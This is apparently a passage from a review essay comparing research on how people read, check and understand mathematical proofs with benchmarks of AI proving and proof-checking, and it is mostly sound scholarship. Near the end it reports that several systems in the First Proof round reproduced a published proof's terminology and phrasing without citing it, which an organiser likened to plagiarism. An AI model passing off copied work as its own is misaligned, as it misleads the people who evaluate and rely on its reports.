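The tests would still be useful if they predicted how well a system could prove theorems, but none of these studies measured that. The closest evidence concerns easier mathematics. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 elementary number tasks, such as comparing decimals, and word problems. With little time to reason, Gemini 3 did best on the elementary tasks, at 92.5%, and worst on the word problems, at 26.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on the elementary tasks and 96.8%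 on the word problems. Three families of models are too few to establish a general pattern, and Gemini's word-problem score is low enough to suggest a problem with the test. But the results don't support the idea that basic numerical skill predicts success even at school mathematics.

Fu and colleagues found that models with a more orderly, compressed number scale were generally better at counting objects. But their stronger models were also mostly newer and larger, so the scale may not be why they counted better.

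*SenseMath* also includes an experiment in which models were trained on solutions that used shortcuts. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 65% to 68% for Qwen3-8B and from 21.5% to 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the models had practised on worked solutions to similar problems, so they may have learned more than number sense. To establish a link between number sense and proving, researchers would need to test many provers on both, and allow for larger and newer models tending to do better at most things.

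### What number tests can diagnose

The best case for these tests is that some principles psychologists use to study children's counting apply to all counting, whether or not models resemble people. A correct count must include every object exactly once, and the total must not depend on where the count starts.

Jia and colleagues tested these principles by letting models put numbered tags on the objects in a picture. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags on a picture of 25 apples and answered 24. An ordinary test would only record a wrong answer, but the tags show that the model missed one apple and correctly reported the number it had tagged. On pictures of dots, by contrast, GPT-5 mini's answer matched the number of tags it had placed only 67% of the time.

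They also asked models to count the same dots in opposite orders. Flash-Lite got the same total on 44% of the pictures. It got the same total on only 65% when it repeated a count in the same order, so some of the inconsistency had nothing to do with order. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about equally consistent in both tests, at 86% and 87%. This is a real difference between the models, and it concerns a basic fact about number, that counting order doesn't change the total, rather than a human quirk.

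The models might have placed tags without using them to count, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying without using it to add. To test this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed a correct tag before showing the picture to the model again. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of trials, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags, also in 84% of trials. This is good evidence that it used the tags to count. The tags rarely made the models more accurate, but they made some mistakes much easier to explain.

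None of this shows that a model that counts well can understand a proof. But researchers could use the same method on AI provers, testing a principle directly and then interfering with the work to see whether the answer changes. *SenseMath*'s pairing of problems would also be useful. If a prover extended the Gaussian method to x² + 2y² but also to sums of three squares, where it fails, it would be making the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini, which treated every problem as having a shortcut.

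## How people read, check and understand proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have built tests of whether people understand a proof, and they have watched students and mathematicians decide whether proofs are correct. This research is a more promising starting point for AI tests based on human learning than tests of number sense, which were not designed to measure understanding of proofs.

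### Seven parts of proof comprehension

University students often show that they know a proof by writing it out, which some can do from memory. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposed asking students about a proof they have read. Its model extends one for school geometry to university mathematics.

Their model has seven parts. The table applies each one to the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares, where α* is the conjugate of α and a² + b² is the norm of a + bi.

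| Part | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Which of 5, 6, 7 and 8 are norms of Gaussian integers? | 5 = 2² + 1² and 8 = 2² + 2² |
| Logical status and proof framework | Does the proof show that if xy is a sum of two squares, then x and y are too? | No, it assumes that x and y are. The reverse is false, since 3 × 6 = 3² + 3² |
| Justification of claims | Why does αβ · α*β* equal αα* · ββ*? | The order of multiplication doesn't matter |
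| Summary | What is the main idea? | Sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply |
| Modular structure | What would be missing without the part that identifies norms with sums of two squares? | Norms would still multiply, but nothing would follow about squares |
| Transfer | Does the same result hold for numbers of the form a² + 2b²? | Yes, by the same method with √−2 |
| Illustration by example | Follow the proof for 10 × 13 | (3 + i)(3 + 2i) = 7 + 9i, so 130 = 7² + 9² |

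The logical status of a statement is its role in the argument, such as an assumption or a conclusion. The framework is the overall form of the proof, such as a direct proof or a proof by contradiction. A module is a part of the proof that establishes its own result.

A full answer to the transfer question would start from

(a + b√−2)(c + d√−2) = (ac − 2bd) + (ad + bc)√−2.

The norm of a + b√−2 is a² + 2b², and norms multiply as before, so

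(a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)².

Students can sometimes answer such questions by matching symbols. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues suggest asking why a choice in the proof was appropriate, or offering a poor choice and asking why it fails. In this proof, an examiner could suggest √2 in place of √−2. The algebra still works, but (a + b√2)(a − b√2) = a² − 2b², so the result is about numbers of the form a² − 2b² instead of a² + 2b².

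The mathematicians interviewed also mentioned two kinds of understanding that earlier research had not discussed. One is recognising where a proof stops being routine, which in the Gaussian proof is surely the introduction of i. The other is seeing why the obvious approach fails. For this theorem, that means seeing that multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of four squares but doesn't show how to reduce them to two.

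### Turning the questions into a test

Anyone who knows the proof can write seven questions like these, but it is much harder to show that the answers measure comprehension. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Kristen Lew, Jimmy de la Torre and Keith Weber tried to show this for three proofs that undergraduates often study, and published the resulting multiple-choice tests in 2017.

A project summary on Grantome, a website about research grants, describes how the researchers developed the tests. They used the seven-part model to write open-ended questions, which a small group of mathematics students answered in interviews. Those answers helped them write the multiple-choice versions. They then gave the tests to a large sample, removed some questions and interviewed more students about the rest. The three tests had 201, 192 and 152 takers.

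The interviews matter because a student can pick the right option for a bad reason, as Benny often did. Statistics can show a test's internal consistency, which is how far students who do well on some of the questions also do well on the rest. All three tests had a value above 0.7, on a scale where a value near 1 means high consistency.

One of the tests, on a proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable (no list can include them all), worked less well when 143 students at an English university took it. They averaged only 4.2 out of 12, and the test's internal consistency fell to 0.53. Guessing may explain part of the fall, because the test was hard for them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about giving such a test to an AI prover, since even a carefully built test may not work as well with a new group of people.

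Each proof also needs its own test, and Weber and Savić acknowledge in *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving* (2025) that building one takes a lot of work. Lecturers can use the model less formally. *Proof comprehension questions* (University of Edinburgh, 2021) describes this approach in an analysis course, where students scored about 75% on average.

Davies (2020) developed a different method in *Comparative Judgment and Proof* that works for any proof. Students write a short summary of the proof. Judges who know the mathematics then choose the better of two summaries at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. The 143 English students also summarised the uncountability proof, in at most 40 words, and 11 judges made 1,573 comparisons. The judges were fairly consistent with each other, but the summary scores correlated at only 0.28 with scores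 on the more consistent questions in the multiple-choice test. Writing a summary may be a separate skill, although an unreliable test would also lower the correlation.

The judges preferred summaries that explained the proof's contradiction and mentioned the objects that produce it, which suggests they were rewarding comprehension. However, Davies and Jones (2021), in *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, found that judges also frequently assessed summaries by the conventions of proof writing. That could be a problem when testing language models, which might write in a polished mathematical style whether or not they had understood the proof.

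### Students and faulty proofs

Comprehension tests usually assume that the proof is correct, but tests of validation don't. Annie Selden and John Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge whether four arguments proved that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Weber (2008) reports in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* that the students' first verdicts were no better than chance. The verdicts improved after the interview questions made the students reconsider.

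The argument that the Seldens considered valid starts with an n that is not a multiple of 3, so n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these numbers are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so n² is not a multiple of 3 either. One of the faulty arguments begins by assuming that n = 3m, which is what it is supposed to prove.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates who had done well in the subject at school.

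| Argument | Main weakness | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 divides n, by odd and even cases | Treats a number with remainder 1 as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 divides n, by contradiction | Awkward wording | 7 | 11 |
| 3 divides n, directly | Omits the key reason | 5 | 4 |
| 3 divides n, starting from n = 3m | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
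| The integral of 1/x is ln x + c | Leaves assumptions unstated | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | Relies on a false statement | 0 | 8 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected them, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases.

The argument about primes doesn't prove the theorem, although the theorem is true. It starts from the assumption that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying these primes together and adding 4 gives a number that also leaves remainder 1. The next step relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1, but 9 = 3 × 3 is a counterexample because 3 leaves remainder 3.

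A similar argument works for primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so a number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. A student who understood that proof should be able to explain why the method fails for primes that leave remainder 1. One faulty proof can therefore test both validation and transfer, which would make it a useful item for an AI prover.

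An examiner who asks an AI prover whether a proof is valid should also ask it to identify any mistake. In a 2005 study that Weber describes, 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. A test that counted only correct verdicts would have credited all six with finding the mistake.

### How mathematicians check a proof

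Weber also asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, which was not the research field of any of them. The arguments included the Seldens' four and up to four harder ones. Between them, the mathematicians read 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 of these, or 54%, immediately and without comment. They rejected 20 and couldn't make up their minds about six. That left 77 statements that they accepted after some thought:

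| What persuaded the mathematician | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| An informal argument | 33 |
| One or more examples | 19 |
| A proof of the step | 15 |
| Something else | 10 |

The mathematicians may have checked simple steps mentally without mentioning it, so the 54% doesn't measure carelessness. But they openly worked out a proof for only 15 of the 225 statements.

One of the harder arguments relies on the fact that a number can't be a perfect square if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. One mathematician proved this for odd squares by writing (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, and even squares are multiples of 4. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and accepted the claim. In another case, a mathematician tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. This is true because 9 leaves remainder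 1 when divided by 8, so every power of 9 does too, including 3ᵃ when a is even.

The mathematicians generally used their knowledge of numbers to choose informative examples. The one who squared 5, 6, 7 and 8 thought examples were less useful in topology. These results fit Avigad's view that mathematicians' confidence in a proof comes from understanding it, but they also show that this confidence can come from much less than a proof.

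Six of the eight also said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's, and four were more inclined to assume that an odd step was wrong if a student had written it. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that mathematicians sometimes rely on the fact that other mathematicians have read a proof. Experts who grade proofs by people and AI provers should therefore not know who wrote each one, because their grades may otherwise partly reflect what they expect of machines.

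### What readers look at

People can't always say how they check a proof, so Inglis and Alcock recorded where students and mathematicians looked while checking one. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with the students' 53. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

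In the argument about primes, some lines follow from the one before only if the reader supplies a reason, while others just introduce a definition. Inglis and Alcock counted how often people looked back from a line to the previous one and then returned. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on the steps that needed a reason than on the steps that didn't. The students also looked back more on the steps that needed a reason, but only 5.0 times more, so they put less effort into them.

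Eye movements don't reveal what a reader was thinking, and an AI prover has none to record. But an examiner could test whether a prover can identify the steps that need attention by removing the reason for an important step from one copy of a proof and the reason for a trivial step from another, then seeing which omission the prover flags.

The recordings also contradicted what mathematicians say about how they read proofs. Several of Weber's participants said they first read through a proof to get an overview and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians did not do this. On average, half their reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so.

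These proofs were short, so there may have been little to gain from skimming them. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no sign of skimming in research papers either. Expert mathematicians seem to be capable of being wrong about how they work, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was when it explained its addition. An examiner shouldn't treat such explanations, from people or models, as a record of what happened.

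### Is there a human standard to borrow?

The Seldens, who had not tested any mathematicians, wrote that mathematicians agree to a remarkable degree about whether a proof is valid. In the later studies, mathematicians agreed about clear mistakes but disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

In the direct argument that 3 divides n, for example, the student states that n × n is a multiple of 3 and concludes that n is too. This follows from the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. But the student doesn't mention the theorem, and anyone allowed to use it would have almost nothing left to prove. Five of Weber's eight mathematicians judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said its validity depended on what the student's class had already proved.

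The argument about the integral of 1/x split the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study evenly. For any k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant. The argument chooses the constant so that the integral becomes

(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1),

and then lets k approach −1. For x = 2, this expression is about 0.718 when k = −0.9 and 0.696 when k = −0.99, and it approaches ln 2, which is about 0.693. One mathematician objected that the argument doesn't say how it defines e or the logarithm, so it might be circular. Another thought that it was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood".

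In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians about a short calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Mathematicians who accepted it usually kept to their verdict even after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had only missed the problem, the objection should have changed their minds, so the mathematicians seem to have differed in their standards rather than in their success at finding mistakes.

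Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but they disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They also knew that many of their colleagues might not share their judgement. Repeating the survey would be useful because opinions about computer-assisted proofs may have changed now that Lean has checked famous results.

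So a test of proof validation for AI can borrow a human standard for clear mistakes, but people disagree about which gaps are acceptable. The examiner would have to specify who the proof is for and what it may assume. A prover is not necessarily wrong to accept or reject the argument about the integral of 1/x. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, sensibly surveyed 228 mathematicians about common faults in proofs before writing a multiple-choice test of validation, which 187 students then tried.

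### Does checking a proof show that you understand it?

Checking and understanding are much harder to separate in people than in software. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study relied on their understanding of numbers to decide which steps to believe, and all said they read proofs for more than correctness. Three said they often cared more about the insight in a proof than whether it was valid.

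In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) recorded the eye movements of students and mathematicians who read proofs either to check them or to understand them. The instructions made almost no difference to their eye movements. Perhaps people do much the same thing in both cases, though they could also be thinking about different things while looking at the same lines.

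However, in preliminary exam results from 30 people, Lai found signs that the ability to check whether a conclusion follows might be separate from the ability to see the logical structure of an argument. The sample is too small to settle the matter. A better study would give a large group of students both a validation test and a comprehension test, and measure how often a student does well on one and badly on the other.

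Comprehension may also have separate parts. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested a format that presents a proof's main ideas before its details. Students who read a proof in this format were better at recognising a good summary than those who read an ordinary version. But they did somewhat worse on questions about justification, transfer and examples, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. Some students complained that the proofs "jumped around".

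Davies, however, argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics is a single dimension, so students who are good at one part of it tend to be good at the others. The two findings are compatible. A new format might improve every reader's summaries but weaken their grasp of details, while the best students still scored highest on both. If Davies is right, a teacher can learn a good deal about a student from a few questions. An examiner can't assume the same of AI provers, whose training may have included far more summaries of proofs than explanations of why an approach fails. Until someone shows that these abilities also go together in AI provers, the examiner should test all seven parts and report the scores separately.

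### Teaching students to explain proofs to themselves

Differences between good and poor readers don't show what makes someone a good reader. Inglis and Alcock describe how researchers on science learning dealt with this problem. The researchers first noticed that students who were better at solving physics problems had explained more of the textbook to themselves as they read. They then asked school students to explain a biology text to themselves, and found that these students learned more than others who had read it twice.

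Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis tried the same approach with proofs in 2014. Their training is now a booklet, Loughborough University's *How to Read Proofs*. After each line, students should look for the main ideas, try to explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or what they already know, and consider any questions the line raises. Students who worked through the booklet before reading a proof scored 30% higher on a comprehension test than a control group. The training also improved their attention to the proof's logical connections.

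In the Gaussian proof, for example, a student might read N(αβ) = N(α)N(β) and only put it into words, saying that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. To explain the line, the student would have to say that it holds because the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and that the proof uses it to turn xy into a single norm.

Giving students the explanations seems to help less. Alcock designed "e-proofs", which highlight the logical links in a proof on screen and let readers ask for explanations of them. Fuller and colleagues report that students who used an e-proof did no better on later tests than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture. Students may have to work out the connections themselves to benefit fully. This is evidence against the idea that AI provers could make their proofs understandable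 just by adding more explanation.

Weber and Savić say that researchers still need to find out which kinds of self-explanation work and why. Self-explanation would also be worth testing on AI provers. One copy of a model could explain each line of an unfamiliar proof before answering questions about it, while another read the proof and wrote about as much text on something else. The amount of text should match because language models can do better simply by writing more before they answer. If the first copy still did better on questions about transfer, that would be some reason to think that explaining the proof had helped the model use the proof's ideas.

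## How AI systems do on tests of proof comprehension

A search of AI preprints found no study that had given a language model a proof-comprehension test designed for people. A model could take one of the 2017 multiple-choice tests that Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues built for students in minutes. The scores might not mean much, because the tests cover standard proofs that surely appear many times in models' training data.

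AI researchers have instead built their own benchmarks, mostly to test whether models can write proofs or catch mistakes in them. Some of these come close to testing parts of the seven-part model of proof comprehension, especially the justification of claims.

### Judging proofs by other models

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying, marked the proofs correct or incorrect.

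A range of models then judged 292 of these proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when its verdict was the majority of five attempts. When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so GPT-5 was about as good a judge as they were. Weaker models were much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the proofs were correct.

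Showing the models a correct solution to the problem made little difference. GPT-5's score, for example, went from 89.3% to 89.0%. This suggests that the models' mistakes came from how they read the proof rather than from not knowing how to solve the problem. Four models judged their own proofs and each other's, and three of them did worst on their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the others' proofs, depending on which model wrote them.

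*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) used harder proofs and stricter marking. Experts with doctoral-level training analysed 888 proofs that models had written for university and doctoral exam problems, and separated fatal mistakes from ones that an author could easily repair. Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. In the stricter of two scores, a model's explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis. The table gives the results for five of the models.

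| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest overall under the stricter marking, with 65.1 out of 100. Like some of the students in the 2005 study, the five models sometimes rejected a faulty proof for the wrong reason, so a test that recorded only verdicts would have overestimated all of them.

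Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's verdict had varied from one attempt to the next, and left out the easy cases, so the scores don't show that models got worse at checking after 2025. They also compared the models with the experts' analysis, not with a second group of human judges, so we don't know how well other mathematicians would do.

Rejecting a valid proof is weaker evidence of poor comprehension than accepting a false step. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a serious mistake. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports similar strictness in a small study of an undergraduate course. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, agreed with the graduate assistants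 only 67% of the time. It often spotted the same mistakes but penalised them more heavily, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course didn't require.

The newest result on checking proofs comes from *SnapJudge* (2026), published in October, which had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the flaws in proofs from withdrawn submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model had a 0.81 probability of giving a worse rating to a proof with a flaw that reviewers had pointed out than to one they had called correct, where guessing would give 0.5. This suggests real but imperfect skill at checking. The figure can't be converted into a score on the earlier benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much models have improved since July.

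### Whether good provers are good checkers

Kong and colleagues also had the models write proofs. Thirty-one of the doctoral-level problems appeared in both halves of the benchmark, so one can compare how well a model proved theorems with how well it checked proofs of the same theorems.

Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between proving and overall checking scores was only 0.21. But proving scores correlated at 0.78 with rejecting faulty proofs and at −0.49 with accepting valid ones. The stronger provers tended to be stricter, so they caught more mistakes but also rejected more valid proofs. On these problems, GPT-5.5 scored highest for proving, at 62.1, but had a middling checking score of 58.0. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored only 36.0 for proving but highest for checking, at 68.1. With eleven models and thirty-one problems, these correlations are rough.

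GPT-5.5 also missed a kind of mistake in other work that it rarely made in its own. Structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, accounted for only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, but 25 of the 112 faulty proofs it accepted contained them.

The ability to write proofs and the ability to check them can differ in people too, at least among beginners. In Inglis and Alcock's study, undergraduates accepted about half of the clearly faulty arguments, while mathematicians rejected them all. Even a model as strong as GPT-5.5 accepted about a quarter of the faulty proofs it read. These results don't establish that expertise makes the two abilities more closely matched in people but not in AI, because the people read short arguments about elementary mathematics and the models read much harder ones. A fair comparison would need students, mathematicians and models to write and check proofs of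 the same theorems.

### Steps without any mathematics in them

A model might accept a false step because it doesn't know the subject. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried to remove that possibility with ProofGrid, a benchmark described in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Most of its 15 tasks use a simple logical language in which letters stand for unspecified statements. For example, a proof can start from P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", then derive Q and then R. Some tasks require a model to write a proof, some to check one, and some to restore missing parts, such as Q in this example. A program marks the answers, so the scores don't depend on anyone's standards.

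Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released since late 2024 and found large differences between them. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The best models did well on several basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remained far from solved. Many models were overconfident about their answers when they filled gaps in proofs made of equations.

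The most useful finding for testing comprehension is that models often wrote a false inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when given it alone. Even the best models did this. These models can apply the relevant rule, but not reliably within a longer argument. The students in Selden and Selden's study had a similar weakness, since their verdicts improved when questions made them reconsider. An examiner who tested an AI prover only on isolated steps would overestimate how well it could follow a proof.

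ProofGrid can't test whether a model understands the idea behind a proof, because its proofs have no subject matter. For the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares, it could test something like whether a model can tell if each line follows from the previous ones, but not whether the model understands why someone would introduce a square root of −1.

### Restoring a hidden formula

Real proofs are harder to turn into questions with clear answers. *Mask-Proof* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) hides one formula in a proof from a recent research paper and asks a model to restore it. The team started with 403 papers from August to October 2025 and ended with 292 questions, which mathematicians checked. Each question includes the definitions and earlier results that the step depends on. Another model checks whether an answer is equivalent to the original formula, and it agreed with experts 96.8%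 of the time.

The 17 models scored from 8.1% (Qwen3-14B) to 63.3% (GPT-5.2). In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had to find a pair of matrices that corresponded to a polynomial f(x, y). Its answer looked almost identical to the original, but two wrong signs meant that the matrices corresponded to f(x, −y).

Scores depended heavily on which formulas were hidden. Zhang and colleagues had software pick formulas that a reader couldn't easily guess from the surrounding lines. When they hid formulas at random instead, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.1% to 50.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 29.0% to 74.4%, so it no longer scored below the version that reasons before answering.

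The Gaussian proof shows how a model could guess. One line is

N(αβ) = αβ · α*β* = αα* · ββ* = N(α)N(β).

If an examiner hid αα* · ββ*, anyone who knew that N(α) means αα* could recover it by working backwards from the end of the line, without noticing that the step depends on being able to multiply in any order. That reason would be the answer to a question about the justification, but the answers in this benchmark are always formulas.

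Some steps were harder than others even after this selection. Three of the stronger models averaged about 37% on steps that applied a lemma or theorem. They averaged 58.1% on steps from direct proofs and 24.3% on steps from proofs that split a problem into cases.

Restoring a step is also much easier than writing the whole proof. Zhang and colleagues hid steps in proofs of competition problems. Experts had already graded the models' own attempts at the same problems. The model o3 restored 52.9% of the hidden steps but earned only 20.5% of the available marks for its full proofs. The two methods ranked seven models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.79. Hidden steps may therefore be an easy way to compare models, though they can't show that a model could have planned the proof.

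### What goes wrong when models write proofs

Mistakes in a proof can show what its author has failed to understand. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 proof problems from school and undergraduate mathematics and sorted the failures into ten types. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 59.5% of the problems, while OpenAI's o1 and an early version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 14%. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, but the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

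Four types of failure dominated in all the models:

- **Breaking a rule of logic or algebra.** From a < b and c < d, a proof might conclude that a − c < b − d. This is false when a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 5, because 0 is not less than −4.
- **Using an unstated assumption.** A proof might differentiate a function that is only known to be continuous.
- **Arguing vaguely.** A proof might say that a series obviously converges because its terms get smaller.
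- **Leaving out an essential part.** A proof by induction might state the hypothesis and never show how one case leads to the next.

Omissions in a model's proof, like those in a student's, don't clearly show a lack of understanding. The judge, another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes marked a proof as incomplete because it correctly used an advanced theorem without proving it. A model that writes such a proof may understand the argument but misjudge what its reader will accept. That explanation is less plausible when the model breaks a rule of algebra.

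Guo and colleagues also told three models to look for particular kinds of mistake in their own reasoning. The best version of these instructions raised one model's score from 24.5% to 29%, another's from 21% to 24.5%, and the third's from 37% to 37.5%. Students who trained in self-explanation improved much more, but they were answering questions about a proof they had read, so this comparison is not evidence that self-explanation works for people and not for models.

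### Arithmetic under unfamiliar names

A prover that understands a definition should be able to use it under any name. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from a few basic rules. Two of the rules define addition:

a + 0 = a and a + succ(b) = succ(a + b),

where succ(b) is the successor of b, the next number. From rules like these, a player has to prove facts such as a + b = b + a.

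Li's version, the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, scrambles the names. Addition might become `xq`, zero `j` and the successor `kv`, so that the rules read

xq(a, j) = a and xq(a, kv(b)) = kv(xq(a, b)).

The logic hasn't changed, so a proof of the original fact still works after the same renaming. But the names no longer indicate that the problem is about addition. Li gave five models the game's 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, with five attempts at each problem, and Lean checked the answers.

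All five models took significantly longer when the names were scrambled. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became significantly less accurate, but the three that Li classes as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2) did not. Li concludes that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had relied on familiar names, while the reasoning models could reason from the structure alone.

The accuracy result is good evidence against pure memorisation in the three reasoning models, though GPT-5's result was close to the usual threshold for significance and a test of 68 problems could easily miss a small drop. The slowdown is harder to interpret. Familiar names may help a model recall useful facts, as they surely help people, but random strings also tend to break into more tokens, so a model may need longer just to read and write them. A model could also, in principle, have recognised the scrambled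 rules, since they still describe the natural numbers, although Li saw no sign of this in the answers.

None of the five models is current, and newer ones might not lose any accuracy. A harder version of the test would use rules that don't match any familiar system.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

The First Proof project avoids memorised solutions by using research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, in June 2026, seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. The best of the four systems was ProofCouncil, in which OpenAI's model could consult models from other companies. Castelvecchi (2026) reports a score of six out of ten for ProofCouncil in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven and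 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, four or five. It gives ranges because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions.

The referees' comments are better evidence of comprehension than the scores. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that the solutions tended to spell out routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. For mathematicians, understanding a proof includes knowing where it stops being routine. A system that skips the hard step may have failed to identify it as hard or been unable to prove it, and readers can't tell which from the finished text.

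Problem 2, from discrete geometry, is the closest thing in these benchmarks to a test of transfer. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published a solution to an analogous problem, and three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting that proof. Several of the solutions reused his terminology, his labels B, T, D and H, and his phrasing, in places line by line. None of them cited his paper. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that if a human had done this, "one might call it plagiarism".

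The systems still had to work out how the old argument applied to the new problem, and the referees accepted the result. This was transfer, but to a similar problem and with a published proof to follow. A reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper would have given the systems far too much credit. Williams thought the unsolved problems tended to be less similar to anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt, who worked on ProofCouncil, said that in some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea.

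Not every success was of this kind. One system solved Problem 5, about random processes, by a new route that impressed the referees.

Newer systems have overtaken these results. The third round, in October 2026, had ten new problems and five systems, which First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists with the models behind them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each:

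| System | Main models | Correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems, and that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the results of the two rounds, because both the problems and the marking had changed. The systems have very probably improved, but by how much is uncertain.

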